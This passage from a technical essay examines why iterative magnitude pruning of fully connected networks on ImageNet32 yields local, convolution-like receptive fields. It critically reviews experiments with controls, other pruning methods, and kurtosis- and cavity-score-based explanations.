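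Pellegrini and Biroli therefore deleted whole units from the trained sparse network, starting with either the most or the least connected, and measured accuracy without retraining. Accuracy fell much faster when the most connected units were removed first. The text describes this comparison by the number of weights removed, but the graph's caption refers to the number of units. The difference matters because fifty highly connected units hold many more weights than fifty sparsely connected ones, so removing them would hurt accuracy more even if every weight were equally useful. Without retraining, the test also cannot show that the task requires the highly connected units.

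### How far apart the surviving pixels are

The second measurement uses the positions of the pixels. For every unit, take all pairs of pixels that still feed it and record the displacement d from one to the other, as a number of pixels across and a number of pixels down. Then add up the pairs at each displacement over all the units:

S(d) = Σⱼ Σ mᵢⱼ mᵢ′ⱼ, where the inner sum runs over all pairs (i, i′) whose displacement is d.

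The product mᵢⱼ mᵢ′ⱼ is 1 only if unit j has kept both pixels, so S(d) is a count.

Take a unit that kept three pixels in a vertical line, at positions (10, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 12), where the first number is the column and the second the row. Two pairs are one row apart and one pair is two rows apart. Each pair counts twice, once in each direction, and each pixel also pairs with itself at displacement (0, 0). Now take a unit that kept three scattered pixels, at (3, 5), (20, 9) and (12, 28). Its pairs all have different displacements:

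| Displacement (across, down) | Three pixels in a line | Three scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 each | 0 |
| (0, 2) and (0, −2) | 1 each | 0 |
| (17, 4) and (−17, −4) | 0 | 1 each |
| (9, 23) and (−9, −23) | 0 | 1 each |
| (−8, 19) and (8, −19) | 0 | 1 each |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

Both units have three inputs and nine pairs, so they look the same in the histogram of inputs. Their difference in S(d) grows when many units contribute. A second vertical line anywhere in the image adds its pairs at the same displacements, raising the count at (0, 1) from 2 to 4, while a second scattered unit will almost certainly add its pairs at new displacements. On a map of S(d) with zero displacement in the middle, local masks therefore produce a bright centre, and a shared preference for vertical lines produces a vertical streak.

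Some brightness in the centre is unavoidable because a 32 by 32 image contains more close pairs of pixels than distant ones. A unit connected to every pixel has (32 − |a|)(32 − |b|) pairs at displacement (a, b) within one colour. That makes 992 pairs at (0, 1), 256 at (16, 16) and one at (31, 31). Random pruning reduces these counts but, averaged over many units, keeps their proportions the same. A peak is therefore evidence of locality only if it is clearly narrower than the one these counts produce.

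In the masks from iterative magnitude pruning, inputs to the same unit tend to lie close together, whether they belong to the same colour channel or to different ones. Horizontal and vertical displacements between these inputs are somewhat more common than diagonal ones. Both tendencies become stronger with further pruning. Maps of these displacements look very different for the dense layer and for randomly pruned layers than for iterative magnitude pruning.

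Because S(d) counts pairs, heavily connected units influence it disproportionately. A unit with 100 inputs contributes 10,000 pairs and one with 20 inputs contributes 400, so a few local units could dominate the map even if the rest of the layer had no structure. Pellegrini and Biroli checked for this by drawing separate maps for units with different numbers of inputs. They found locality in all but the least connected units.

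### Lines, colour patches and less orderly masks

Pellegrini and Biroli drew the masks of the 30 most connected units with 1 percent of the weights remaining. Each mask was drawn as a small image in which a coloured dot marks a surviving connection to the red, green or blue value of a pixel. All the masks were well localised. Some covered a single spot, others covered two spots placed symmetrically on the left and right, and a few ran around the edges of the image. Many consisted of horizontal or vertical lines, sometimes parallel lines with a gap of one or two pixels. Several kept the same pixels in two of the three colours.

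A mask shows where a unit's inputs come from, but seeing how the unit uses them requires the trained weights. In the line-shaped masks, positive and negative weights often alternated from one side of the line to the other. A row of positive weights beside an equal row of negative ones produces a total of zero on an evenly lit surface and a large total at a boundary between light and dark, so such a unit detects edges. The pattern resembles a Gabor filter, a small striped patch used to describe how cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Trained convolutional networks usually have similar filters in their first layer. Other units compared patches of complementary colours.

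The photographs that most strongly activated one of these units often belonged to unrelated categories and shared only a local detail, such as an edge in a certain direction. Similar filters also appeared at different places in the image.

Nine sample units from the middle of the ranking, with 20 inputs each, had no well-defined shapes. The maps by number of inputs suggest that their inputs may still lie closer together than chance would predict, but the units are not recognisable as edge detectors. With 20 connections spread over three colours, each unit has few pixels with which to form a shape.

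The examples therefore come from a selected group. The 30 most connected units make up 3 percent of the first layer, and the 120 shown in the appendix make up 12 percent. The examples drawn with their weights were hand-picked from the most connected 5 percent. It is reasonable to look at the units the network seems to rely on most, but this selection doesn't show how many of the 1,024 units have a filter-like pattern. The evidence that masks resemble convolutional filters comes mostly from looking at chosen examples, whereas their locality was measured over the whole layer.

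Counting the surviving connections by pixel instead of by unit shows that, in the networks that performed well, pixels near the centre of the image kept the most connections, with some extra at the edges and corners. Connections were more evenly spread in less accurate networks. LeNet's masks also had more connections near the centre. Unlike digit images, photographs are rarely blank at the edges, but their subjects tend to be in the middle.

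### The second layer

Units in the second hidden layer have no direct connection to the pixels. Pellegrini and Biroli gave each one an effective mask, which contains every pixel that can reach the unit through at least one surviving first-layer unit:

μᵢⱼ = 1 if Σₖ m¹ᵢₖ m²ₖⱼ ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Here m¹ and m² are the masks of the first and second layers, and k runs over the first-layer units. When 0.3 percent of the weights remain, a second-layer unit keeps between three and four of its 1,024 inputs on average, so its effective mask combines only a few first-layer masks.

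The map of S(d) for these effective masks was again fairly local, with the same preference for horizontal and vertical directions. The effective masks of the third layer covered most of the image. Receptive fields also typically widen from layer to layer in convolutional networks, where early units detect small details and later units combine them.

But the second-layer map is weaker evidence than the first-layer map. The pixels within each first-layer mask are close together, so any combination of these masks will contain many close pairs. Even a second layer with randomly chosen inputs would therefore show some locality. A hierarchical second layer would also tend to combine first-layer units that cover neighbouring parts of the image. Three sample units do this, each drawing on first-layer units with similar patterns at nearby positions, much as a convolutional unit does when it responds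 mainly to one filter below it. A fuller test would shuffle the second layer's connections and compare the resulting map with the original.

### Rotated, enlarged and shifted photographs

The preference for horizontal and vertical lines comes from the contents of the photographs, which are full of upright objects and level surfaces, and not from the square grid on which the images are stored. When Pellegrini and Biroli rotated all the photographs by 20 degrees and repeated the experiment, the preferred directions in the masks rotated too.

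They also doubled the resolution to 64 by 64 pixels. With about 0.3 percent of the weights remaining, the masks were still local, and their preference for the two main directions was sharper. Separated parallel lines were also more common. The gaps between these lines are similar to those in dilated convolutions, where the filter skips pixels to cover a wider area with the same number of weights.

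A more serious concern was that the masks might look local only because the network concentrated its connections in the middle of the image, if that is where most photographs have something informative. To remove this bias, Pellegrini and Biroli shifted the training photographs by random amounts, wrapping whatever left one side of the frame around to the other, so that every pixel carried the same information on average over training. The best pruned network then kept about 8 percent of its weights instead of 1 percent, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower than before. Its connections were still local, with an even stronger preference for horizontal and vertical directions.

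So centred photographs do not cause locality, though they seem to affect its form. In the shifted experiment, the masks contained stripes and patches with various orientations and spacings. Pellegrini and Biroli suggest that the compact, Gabor-like filters of the main experiment result from combining such patterns with the central focus of the original photographs. Convolutional filters, by contrast, are compact because their designer fixes their size in advance.

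### Fewer photographs and arbitrary classes

Two further experiments tested whether the structure depends on what the network learns. In one, Pellegrini and Biroli kept the task the same and reduced the training set in steps, down to 2 percent of the photographs, or about 26 per category. The benefit of pruning shrank with the training set and finally disappeared. They compared the masks with about 0.5 percent of the weights remaining. As the training set became smaller, the long tail of highly connected units vanished and the histogram approached the binomial curve for random pruning. The maps of S(d) lost their narrow peak. Units with few inputs lost their locality first, and with 30 percent of the photographs, only units with many inputs still had it.

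Their explanation is that training on fewer photographs leaves more noise in the weights, and once the noise is as large as the useful differences between weights, sorting the weights by size amounts to sorting them at random. Even 5 percent of ImageNet32 is about 64,000 photographs, more than the whole of CIFAR-10, but with 1,000 categories to learn, the network reached only around 2 percent accuracy on it.

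Smaller training sets also change how a network learns. If training still ran for the usual 100,000 steps, a network with 2 percent of the data trained on each photograph about 3,900 times instead of 78. That much repetition encourages memorisation, so the experiment changes both the amount of information and the kind of solution that training finds.

The other experiment kept all the photographs and changed the labels. Pellegrini and Biroli merged the 1,000 categories into ten groups of similar size in two ways. The meaningful grouping put related categories together, in groups such as dogs, other mammals, birds with reptiles, and plants with food. The arbitrary grouping combined categories whose index numbers ended in the same digit. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time either way. Accuracy passed 36 percent with the meaningful groups but reached at best 13 percent with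 the arbitrary ones.

With the meaningful groups, pruning improved accuracy, and the masks had highly connected units and local patterns, though less clear ones than with 1,000 categories. With the arbitrary groups, pruning did not help, and the masks looked like random ones at every level of connectivity. Because both networks trained on the same photographs, the statistics of the images cannot be enough to produce local masks. (They are necessary, however. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, found no local masks after training on artificial images that shared only the averages and pairwise correlations of the photographs.)

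Of two intermediate tasks, one had five meaningful groups and five arbitrary ones. In the other, half of each group's categories were related and half came from elsewhere. Accuracy, the number of highly connected units and the clarity of the masks all declined gradually from the meaningful task, through these two, to the arbitrary one.

The arbitrary task has some learnable structure, so the result does not establish that local masks need meaningful labels. Every photograph of a given category gets the same label, so a network that could recognise the categories could also learn the groups. A network that identified 12 percent of the original categories correctly would get about 21 percent of the arbitrary groups right if its mistakes fell evenly among them. Training directly on the arbitrary groups gave only 13 percent, so the photographs contained usable information that the network failed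 to extract from ten coarse labels. The two conditions differ in whether the network learned something that carries over to new photographs or mostly memorised the old ones, which is also how Pellegrini and Biroli interpret the result.

In all these experiments, local masks and the gain from pruning appear and disappear together. Local connections may make the pruned network more accurate, or a network that has learned general features may have both a local mask and a tolerance for pruning, without one causing the other. An experiment could test this by moving each unit's surviving connections to random pixels, keeping their number the same, and retraining.

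### Other ways of pruning

If sparsity alone produced local masks, other pruning methods would produce them too. The published version of the study, *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge* (2022), adds a comparison with other methods, including one-shot pruning and two methods that prune a network before training, SNIP and SynFlow. It concludes that iterative magnitude pruning is "particularly effective" at bringing out meaningful connections.

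One-shot pruning also produced local masks, but the pattern was less clean than with iterative pruning. Redman and colleagues confirmed this with a modified version of the original code. Their network had two hidden layers instead of three and trained for 40,000 steps with batches of 40 photographs. They pruned it to 2.8 percent of its weights, either in ten rounds or in a single cut. To measure locality, they computed S(d) for each unit, fitted a bell-shaped surface to it and took the width of the bell, which is narrow when the unit's inputs lie close together. Over three independently trained networks, the bells were much narrower for masks from both methods than for random masks, and they were narrowest for the iterative masks.

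Because a one-shot mask comes directly from the dense network, its locality means that the dense network's largest weights already cluster around neighbouring pixels before any pruning. The extra rounds of pruning and retraining make the pattern clearer.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed a way to prune once, before training, by estimating how much each connection affects the loss. The derivation in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) begins by multiplying every weight θⱼ by a switch cⱼ, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is not. Turning off each switch in turn and measuring the change in the loss L would take too long with millions of weights. SNIP uses the slope of the loss at cⱼ = 1 instead. By the chain rule, this slope is the weight multiplied by its gradient, so the score is

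sⱼ = |∂L/∂cⱼ| = |θⱼ · ∂L/∂θⱼ|.

Under SNIP, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.03. SNIP would therefore keep the smaller weight, whereas magnitude pruning would keep the larger.

SNIP computes its gradients from the photographs, so its scores could in principle reflect relationships between neighbouring pixels. In the first layer, a connection's gradient depends on the brightness of its pixel, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. But SNIP multiplies each gradient by a random starting weight, which differs from one pixel to the next, and this probably breaks up any smooth pattern.

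SynFlow uses no photographs at all. Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues, in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, designed it to prevent a layer from losing all its connections. The method works as follows:

1. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
2. Define the strength of a path from an input to an output as the product of the weights along it.
3. Score each weight by the total strength of all the paths that pass through it.
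4. Remove the weights with the lowest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the network is sparse enough.

SynFlow scores a first-layer weight by multiplying its absolute value by the total strength of the paths leading out of the unit it feeds into. All the inputs to a unit share that second factor, so within each unit SynFlow keeps the connections with the largest initial magnitudes. Because the initial weights are random, any locality in a first-layer SynFlow mask would be due to chance, which makes the method a useful check on the measurement of locality.

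Redman and colleagues report that Pellegrini and Biroli found less local masks with both methods than with iterative magnitude pruning. Set side by side, the methods separate the contributions of training, data and repeated cutting:

| Method | Trains before cutting | Uses the photographs | Cuts repeatedly | First-layer masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative magnitude pruning | yes | yes | yes | most local |
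| One-shot magnitude pruning | yes | yes | no | local, but noisier |
| SNIP | no | yes | no | less local than iterative |
| SynFlow | no | no | yes | less local than iterative |
| Random pruning | no | no | no | not local |

SynFlow shows that repeated cutting is not enough without training. One-shot pruning shows that training is enough for some locality without repeated cutting.

Tanaka and colleagues showed that with a single global threshold, SNIP removes a disproportionate share of the weights from the largest layer, which in this network is the first. A mask can look less orderly just because it has fewer connections per unit, so comparisons with SNIP need some care.

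Work on accuracy also suggests that the positions of connections matter more in some masks than in others. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) took the connections that SNIP and SynFlow kept and shuffled them within each layer. The networks trained as well as before or better, whereas networks pruned by magnitude after training did worse after the same shuffling. The SNIP and SynFlow masks thus seem to contribute little beyond how many weights each layer keeps.

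Pellegrini and Biroli compare their masks with those from β-LASSO, Behnam Neyshabur's method of training a fully connected network with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. β-LASSO also produced local connections, on a smaller but heavily augmented set of images. Pressure towards sparsity during training may therefore matter more than the exact pruning rule.

### What it means to recover convolution

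In the title of the preprint, Pellegrini and Biroli ask whether convolutional networks are the winning lottery ticket of fully connected ones. The answer depends on which properties of convolution one has in mind. In a convolutional layer, the weight between a pixel at position r and a copy of a filter at position s depends only on the displacement between them:

w(r, s) = g(r − s), with g = 0 outside a small window.

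Locality means that g is zero outside a small window. The pruned network is local approximately and on average. Its units mostly keep connections to pixels that are close together, but the windows vary in size and shape, and the least connected units have no clear window.

Using the same g at every position s is called weight sharing. A fully connected network has no mechanism for this, because training updates each weight separately. Pellegrini and Biroli found similar masks and similar weights at several positions, which they regard as a sign of partial translation invariance, the tendency to respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. S(d) cannot test this claim because it adds up displacements without regard to position. A thousand vertical lines in one corner would give the same map as a thousand spread evenly over the image. The evidence for repeated filters comes from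 inspecting individual units. Connections cover the image unevenly, with more per pixel in the centre.

The network is too small to hold a copy of each filter at every image position. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 positions, and the first hidden layer has 1,024 units, so copying a single filter to every position would use up the whole layer. Doing the same with 64 different filters would take 65,536 units.

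Pruning also does not make the first layer as small as a convolutional one. With 1 percent of weights remaining, the layer still has about 30,000 weights, each trained separately, compared with 1,728 in the first layer of VGG-19.

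## Why magnitude pruning keeps local features

Magnitude pruning compares weights only by size and uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, so the grouping of large weights must begin in training, as the one-shot masks indicated. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, found further signs of this in a dense fully connected network trained on small photographs. The first-layer units had weights spread over the whole image, but weights from nearby pixels tended to have similar values. An explanation must therefore cover both why training groups the weights in space and why repeated pruning makes the groups tighter.

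In a study presented at the Conference on Parsimony and Learning in March 2025, Redman and colleagues looked to the statistics of photographs, especially those of edges, to explain why magnitude pruning keeps local features.

### What pairwise statistics leave out

The simplest statistical description of a set of photographs gives the average brightness of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels, which measures how strongly the two vary together. These numbers fully determine a Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Other distributions also have nonzero higher-order cumulants, which measure how three or more pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise relationships imply and are all zero in a Gaussian.

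Edges depend on the higher-order cumulants. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. If patterns are equally likely to appear anywhere in the frame, the covariances determine the average strength of each wave but not how the waves line up. At an edge, many waves change from dark to light at the same place. A Gaussian with the same covariances produces the same waves at random offsets, so its images look blurred.

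Two standard methods show the difference. Principal component analysis uses only the covariances between pixels to find the weighted sums that vary most. Independent component analysis first rescales the data so that every direction varies equally, then finds the weighted sums whose values are least Gaussian. Redman and colleagues used each method to extract 64 components from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet32. The principal components were waves that covered the whole image, while many of the independent components were confined to small regions.

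Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, found the same contrast in patches of full-size ImageNet photographs. The independent components of the patches resembled the edge filters in the first layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network, while the directions of greatest variance were waves. Those directions are always waves when the covariance of two pixels depends only on the displacement between them, so a method needs more than covariances to find local features in such data.

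Pruning does not simply reproduce independent component analysis, however. When Redman and colleagues matched each pruning mask to its most similar independent component, most matches were poor.

### Kurtosis

A unit's pre-activation is the total it computes before replacing negative values with zero. Across many photographs, the pre-activation λ has a distribution, and kurtosis is a common measure of how far that distribution is from Gaussian:

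kurt(λ) = E[(λ − μ)⁴] / (E[(λ − μ)²])².

Here E is the average over photographs and μ is the mean of λ. The fourth power gives values far from the mean a large influence, so kurtosis mainly measures how heavy the tails are. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Excess kurtosis is usually the kurtosis minus 3, though Redman and colleagues use the term for the absolute difference from 3.

A variable that is 0 in 90 percent of cases, a in 5 percent and −a in 5 percent has a mean of 0, an average square of 0.1a² and an average fourth power of 0.1a⁴. Its kurtosis is therefore 0.1a⁴ / (0.1a²)² = 10 for any nonzero a.

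An edge detector's pre-activation behaves much like this variable. It is near zero for most small regions of a photograph, which are smooth, and large for the few that contain an edge. A unit with random weights on thousands of pixels has a pre-activation closer to a Gaussian, because sums of many small contributions tend towards that distribution.

Ricci and colleagues followed this change in three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the first-layer outputs started near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In AlexNet, the edge filters formed at the same time. But convolutional filters are local by design, so these results show that training finds non-Gaussian features but not that it makes weights local.

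### Local weights without pruning

Better evidence on locality comes from Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to tell artificial 28 by 28 pixel images with fine patterns from ones with coarser patterns. They made each image by drawing smoothly varying Gaussian values and passing each value through a function that levels off at both ends. A setting called the gain controlled how sharply the function pushed pixels towards its two extremes, and so how sharp the edges were.

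Ingrosso and Goldt trained their network without pruning or a penalty on the weights. It classified more than 98 percent of the images correctly. About half of its hidden units developed local receptive fields, with large weights only in one small region, and the rest developed wave-like weights.

They then replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same covariances. The network did almost as well on the task, but all its units developed waves. This is a strong control, because it removes the edges and leaves a task the network can still learn.

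Ingrosso and Goldt also analysed a simplified network with one hidden unit. The equation for how its weights change has one term that depends on the covariances and another that depends on the fourth-order cumulant, which describes groups of four pixels. The weights became more local as the gain increased when both terms were included, but did not become local at any gain without the fourth-order term.

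Learning from higher-order statistics takes a lot of data. Ricci and colleagues report that in an artificial problem with d inputs and a single non-Gaussian direction, any efficient algorithm needs a number of examples that grows at least as d², and plain SGD needs about d³. This may partly explain why Pellegrini and Biroli's masks lost their local structure as the training set shrank.

The artificial images are much simpler than photographs, and Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure from ordinary training to classify real images. With photographs, the structure emerges only with pruning or a penalty on the weights.

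### The feedback loop

Redman and colleagues proposed that iterative pruning strengthens the effect of edges in every round. Training on photographs makes some weights respond to non-Gaussian features, which are local. Pruning removes weights that dilute those features, so the next round starts with less Gaussian pre-activations, and training then concentrates the weights further. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that pruning produces local receptive fields by "maximally increasing the kurtosis" of the pre-activations.

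If the hypothesis is right, pruning should not produce local masks when the images have no higher-order structure. To test this, Redman and colleagues made a Gaussian copy of ImageNet32. They took 100,000 of the photographs, fitted a separate Gaussian to each colour channel of each class, and drew as many new images from these as there were in the original dataset. After ten rounds of pruning, the masks had no visible structure and the receptive fields were much wider than those from real photographs. The result held in three independently trained networks.

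The copy differs from the photographs in more than its edges. Each Gaussian was fitted to only about 100 images, though one colour channel has 1,024 pixels. Without additional smoothing, images drawn from such a fit can vary in at most 99 independent ways. Fitting the colours separately also removes the pairwise relationships between them.

A more serious problem is that the network may have learned less from the copy. Redman and colleagues used the copy to look for local masks, not to study accuracy. In Pellegrini and Biroli's experiments, local masks disappeared whenever the network failed to generalize to new photographs, even when the photographs themselves were unchanged. A copy that was hard to learn from could have the same effect. Ingrosso and Goldt's control avoids this problem, but it uses artificial images and no pruning. For pruning, the evidence that non-Gaussian statistics are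 necessary comes from one dataset and one architecture.

Redman and colleagues next compared iterative, one-shot and random pruning by measuring the kurtosis of first-layer pre-activations after each round of pruning. They applied the masks to weights from the rewind point, before any retraining, so the differences between methods reflect which weights each one kept. Random pruning did not raise the kurtosis significantly. One-shot pruning raised it, and iterative pruning raised it more, increasing it in almost every round. Kurtosis also rose in the second layer, though it fell slightly in the last rounds.

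Sparsity alone therefore does not explain the increase in kurtosis. But the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Local masks could themselves raise kurtosis, because differences between neighbouring pixels are usually small and occasionally large. Redman and colleagues support their account by pointing out that iterative and one-shot pruning diverged in kurtosis at a lower sparsity than in receptive field width. This would be expected if the change in kurtosis came first, but it could also mean that kurtosis is the more sensitive measurement.

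### The cavity score

To find out which weights are responsible, Redman and colleagues calculated how the kurtosis of a unit changes when a single weight is removed. They called the result the cavity score, after a method in statistical physics that studies a system by taking out one of its parts. Let λᵢ be the pre-activation of unit i, and let λᵢ⁽⁻ʲ⁾ be the same pre-activation without the weight from input j. The score is

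cavity(Wᵢⱼ) = (kurt(λᵢ⁽⁻ʲ⁾) − kurt(λᵢ)) / kurt(λᵢ)  if kurt(λᵢ) > 3,

cavity(Wᵢⱼ) = (kurt(λᵢ) − kurt(λᵢ⁽⁻ʲ⁾)) / kurt(λᵢ)  if kurt(λᵢ) < 3.

The score is positive when removing the weight makes the pre-activation less Gaussian and negative when removing it makes the pre-activation more Gaussian.

Suppose a unit has two independent inputs that contribute equal variance. One carries an edge signal with a kurtosis of 10, as in the earlier example, and the other carries Gaussian noise. Their sum has a kurtosis of 4.75.

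| Weight removed | Kurtosis afterwards | Cavity score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10 | (10 − 4.75) / 4.75 = 1.11 |
| Edge signal | 3 | (3 − 4.75) / 4.75 = −0.37 |

Removing the noise and keeping the edge signal would increase non-Gaussianity. In a real unit with thousands of inputs, removing any one weight changes the kurtosis only slightly.

Redman and colleagues scored every first-layer weight at the rewind point, before any pruning, and grouped the weights by the round in which pruning later removed them. Weights removed in the first two rounds had positive average scores, those removed in the third round averaged about zero, and those that lasted longer had negative averages. Scores from early in the first training run therefore gave some indication of how long a weight would survive.

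They also recalculated the scores after every round, because removing some weights changes the effect of removing others. Each time, the weights that would be removed in the next round had a positive average score, while those removed in later rounds had negative averages. For example, the average for the weights removed in round eight was clearly negative through the first six rounds and became positive only after round seven.

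This timing may partly result from averaging. Random pruning hardly changed the kurtosis, which suggests that the average effect of removing a weight is close to zero. If the weights that will survive have negative scores, the rest must then have positive scores on average, and after round seven the rest are just the weights that round eight will remove. The ordering is more informative, because weights that last longer have lower scores and random pruning would not produce that pattern.

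The evidence that pruning increases kurtosis "maximally" is weaker. A group with a positive average score can include many weights with negative scores, and it need not include the weights with the highest scores. Each score is also for a single weight, while the first round of pruning removes about 900,000 weights from the first layer at once. Two weights on either side of an edge may matter only as a pair, which individual scores do not capture. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that comparing all possible choices is infeasible and describe their result as evidence for a first-order approximation.

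The cavity score also doesn't explain how the pruning rule selects the right weights. Redman and colleagues found no strong relationship between a weight's score and its sign or size. They calculated the scores from weights at step 1,000, whereas pruning ranks the weights at the end of training, 39,000 steps later. Training between those points must make weights with negative scores end up larger, but how it does so is unknown.

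Pruning by cavity score instead of by size would directly test whether non-Gaussianity drives locality. If it does, the resulting masks should be at least as local as those from magnitude pruning. Redman and colleagues suggest developing pruning methods based on the cavity score, but calculating it takes a lot of computation because it requires repeating the kurtosis measurement for each weight and each class.

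### High or low kurtosis

In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) studied a single hidden unit on a task like Ingrosso and Goldt's. They found that its weights become local when the kurtosis of the individual pixels is far enough below 3, which seems to contradict the feedback loop.

In their analysis of early training, the growth of the weight at a given pixel depends on a, a scaled average of the weights around that pixel. For pixels with a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of κ, the growth term is approximately

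φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) · [a + (3 − κ)a³/6].

A second term limits the overall size of the weights. If κ is 3, as for a Gaussian, growth is proportional to a and the relative differences between regions stay the same. If every pixel is either 1 or −1, κ is 1, the lowest possible value. Doubling a from 0.3 to 0.6 then multiplies growth by about 2.17, so the region with the largest weights grows proportionally faster than the others. When κ is above 3, growth is less than proportional and relative differences between regions shrink.

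In simulations with 30 random starts per setting, the weights concentrated on a few pixels when the pixel kurtosis was well below 3 and spread out in waves when it was above 3, in agreement with the analysis. In networks with ten hidden units, the same rule predicted fairly well whether local fields would appear, although some units remained wave-like when the output weights were also trained.

Redman and colleagues noticed the conflict with their own results, in which the kurtosis rose above 3. They suggested that the conflict might come from SGD and its interaction with large image collections. But Lufkin and colleagues' condition applies to single pixels, while Redman and colleagues measured weighted sums of pixels.

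In the same images, the kurtosis of a local unit can rise or fall, depending on whether the unit subtracts neighbouring pixels or adds them. Suppose a pixel is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and its neighbour has the same value 90 percent of the time. Each pixel has a kurtosis of 1. The difference between the two is 0 in 90 percent of cases and 2 or −2 in the rest, so its kurtosis is 10. Their sum has a kurtosis of only about 1.1.

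This may also explain a discrepancy with Ingrosso and Goldt's results. The pre-activations moved away from a Gaussian in both studies, but in opposite directions. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, pre-activation kurtosis fell below 3 as the weights became local, although Redman and colleagues cite the study as showing an increase. Units that add up neighbouring pixels in images with sharp edges would produce this fall.

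Lufkin and colleagues raise the deeper objection that pre-activation kurtosis is the wrong quantity for explaining locality. They proved that, under mild conditions, a single unit learns waves when trained on data from an elliptical distribution (one whose contours of equal probability are ellipses). Some of these distributions have very heavy tails, and in one simulation the weights formed a wave even though the pre-activations had infinite kurtosis.

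In an elliptical distribution, every weighted sum of the inputs has the same kurtosis, so local weights offer no advantage. High kurtosis is therefore not enough to explain locality in general. It may still matter for photographs, where local sums can be much further from Gaussian than sums over the whole image.

### From the size of a weight to its usefulness

A simpler explanation, without kurtosis, is that training may already produce groups of similar weights, with larger ones near the centre of each group. Removing the smallest weights would then leave local patches.

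The local connections from Neyshabur's β-LASSO support this view, because that method also relies on the sizes of weights. At every training step, it updates each weight θ and then sets the small ones to zero:

θ ← θ − η(∂L/∂θ + c · sign(θ)), then θ ← 0 if |θ| < βc.

Here L is the loss, η is the learning rate and c is the strength of the penalty. The factor β, which Neyshabur set to 50, makes the cut more aggressive. As in iterative hard thresholding, a weight at zero can become nonzero again.

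On CIFAR-10, β-LASSO raised the accuracy of a fully connected network from 78.63 to 85.19 percent. A network with local connections built in reached 85.86 percent, and a similar convolutional network reached 87.05 percent. The connections that β-LASSO kept were local but had gaps between the pixels. Neyshabur's explanation is that adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, so skipping some lets a unit cover a larger area with the same number of weights.

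A linear model, which predicts a target by adding up weighted features, is the easiest setting in which to analyse why weight size should indicate usefulness. Elesedy, Kanade and Teh (2020), in *Lottery Tickets in Linear Models*, studied magnitude pruning in this setting, removing one weight per round. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training gives each feature a weight proportional to its alignment with the target. The smallest weight then belongs to the feature that explains the target least. The same holds if the correlations are weak enough.

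When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, magnitude pruning can remove a feature that is more aligned with the target than one it keeps. For example, suppose features A, B and C each have a variance of 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and C is uncorrelated with both. A and B each have an alignment of 0.6 with the target, and C has an alignment of 0.5. Training gives A and B weights of about 0.32 each, because their contributions overlap, and gives C a weight of 0.5. Magnitude pruning therefore removes A or B first, even though C is less aligned with the target. After retraining, the remaining feature of the pair has a weight of 0.6, so the next round of pruning would remove C instead.

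Repeated pruning can thin out a group of redundant pixels in this way without kurtosis playing any role. One-shot pruning might instead discard the whole group, because each pixel had only a small weight. Thinning by repeated pruning could also produce the gaps in Neyshabur's filters and the separated parallel lines in Pellegrini and Biroli's masks.

Elesedy and colleagues also studied targets that depend on only a few features, plus noise. They proved that, with enough examples, magnitude pruning is very likely to keep every feature whose true weight exceeds a chosen threshold, as long as the number of rounds leaves at least as many features as are relevant. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero and that each training run lasts until the weights stop changing. It also requires that no feature be an exact combination of the others, so there must be at least as many examples as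 features.

These results do not extend easily to local masks. Elesedy and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew why weight size is a good guide to which weights to prune in neural networks. Also, the weights a linear model learns when trained on squared error depend only on the covariances among its inputs and between inputs and targets. It would learn the same weights from photographs as from Gaussian images with matching covariances, so it cannot explain why local masks appear for photographs but not for the Gaussian images.

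## What a mask records, and how far it depends on the starting weights

The statistics of photographs may explain a pattern that recurs in every run, such as local receptive fields. But a single mask also depends on the network's random starting weights, the order of the training examples and how the weights are reset to earlier values between rounds. Using a pattern in a mask as evidence about the task requires separating the task's effect from these other influences.

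### Zeros, signs and exact values

A winning ticket consists of the zeros in the pruned positions and the signs and exact sizes of the surviving starting weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) varied each of these three parts, using Frankle and Carbin's LeNet on MNIST and three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with five runs per experiment.

The exact sizes of the starting weights mattered less than their signs. Zhou and colleagues replaced the surviving starting weights with new random values, the old values shuffled within each layer, or a single constant per layer that could be positive or negative. All three versions trained worse than the original ticket, but improved when each new value kept the sign of the weight it replaced. With the signs kept, the shuffled and constant versions did about as well as the original. They concluded that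 training succeeds from almost any starting point with the right signs, but has trouble moving weights through zero.

Setting the pruned weights to zero also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues fixed them at their random starting values instead, the networks generally did worse, though the starting values may have helped at very high sparsity. They think this is because magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that training was already moving towards zero, so setting those weights to zero finishes the movement. To test this, they fixed a pruned weight at zero only if it had shrunk during training, and at its starting value otherwise. These networks did as well as ordinary tickets at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Reversing the rule made them much worse.

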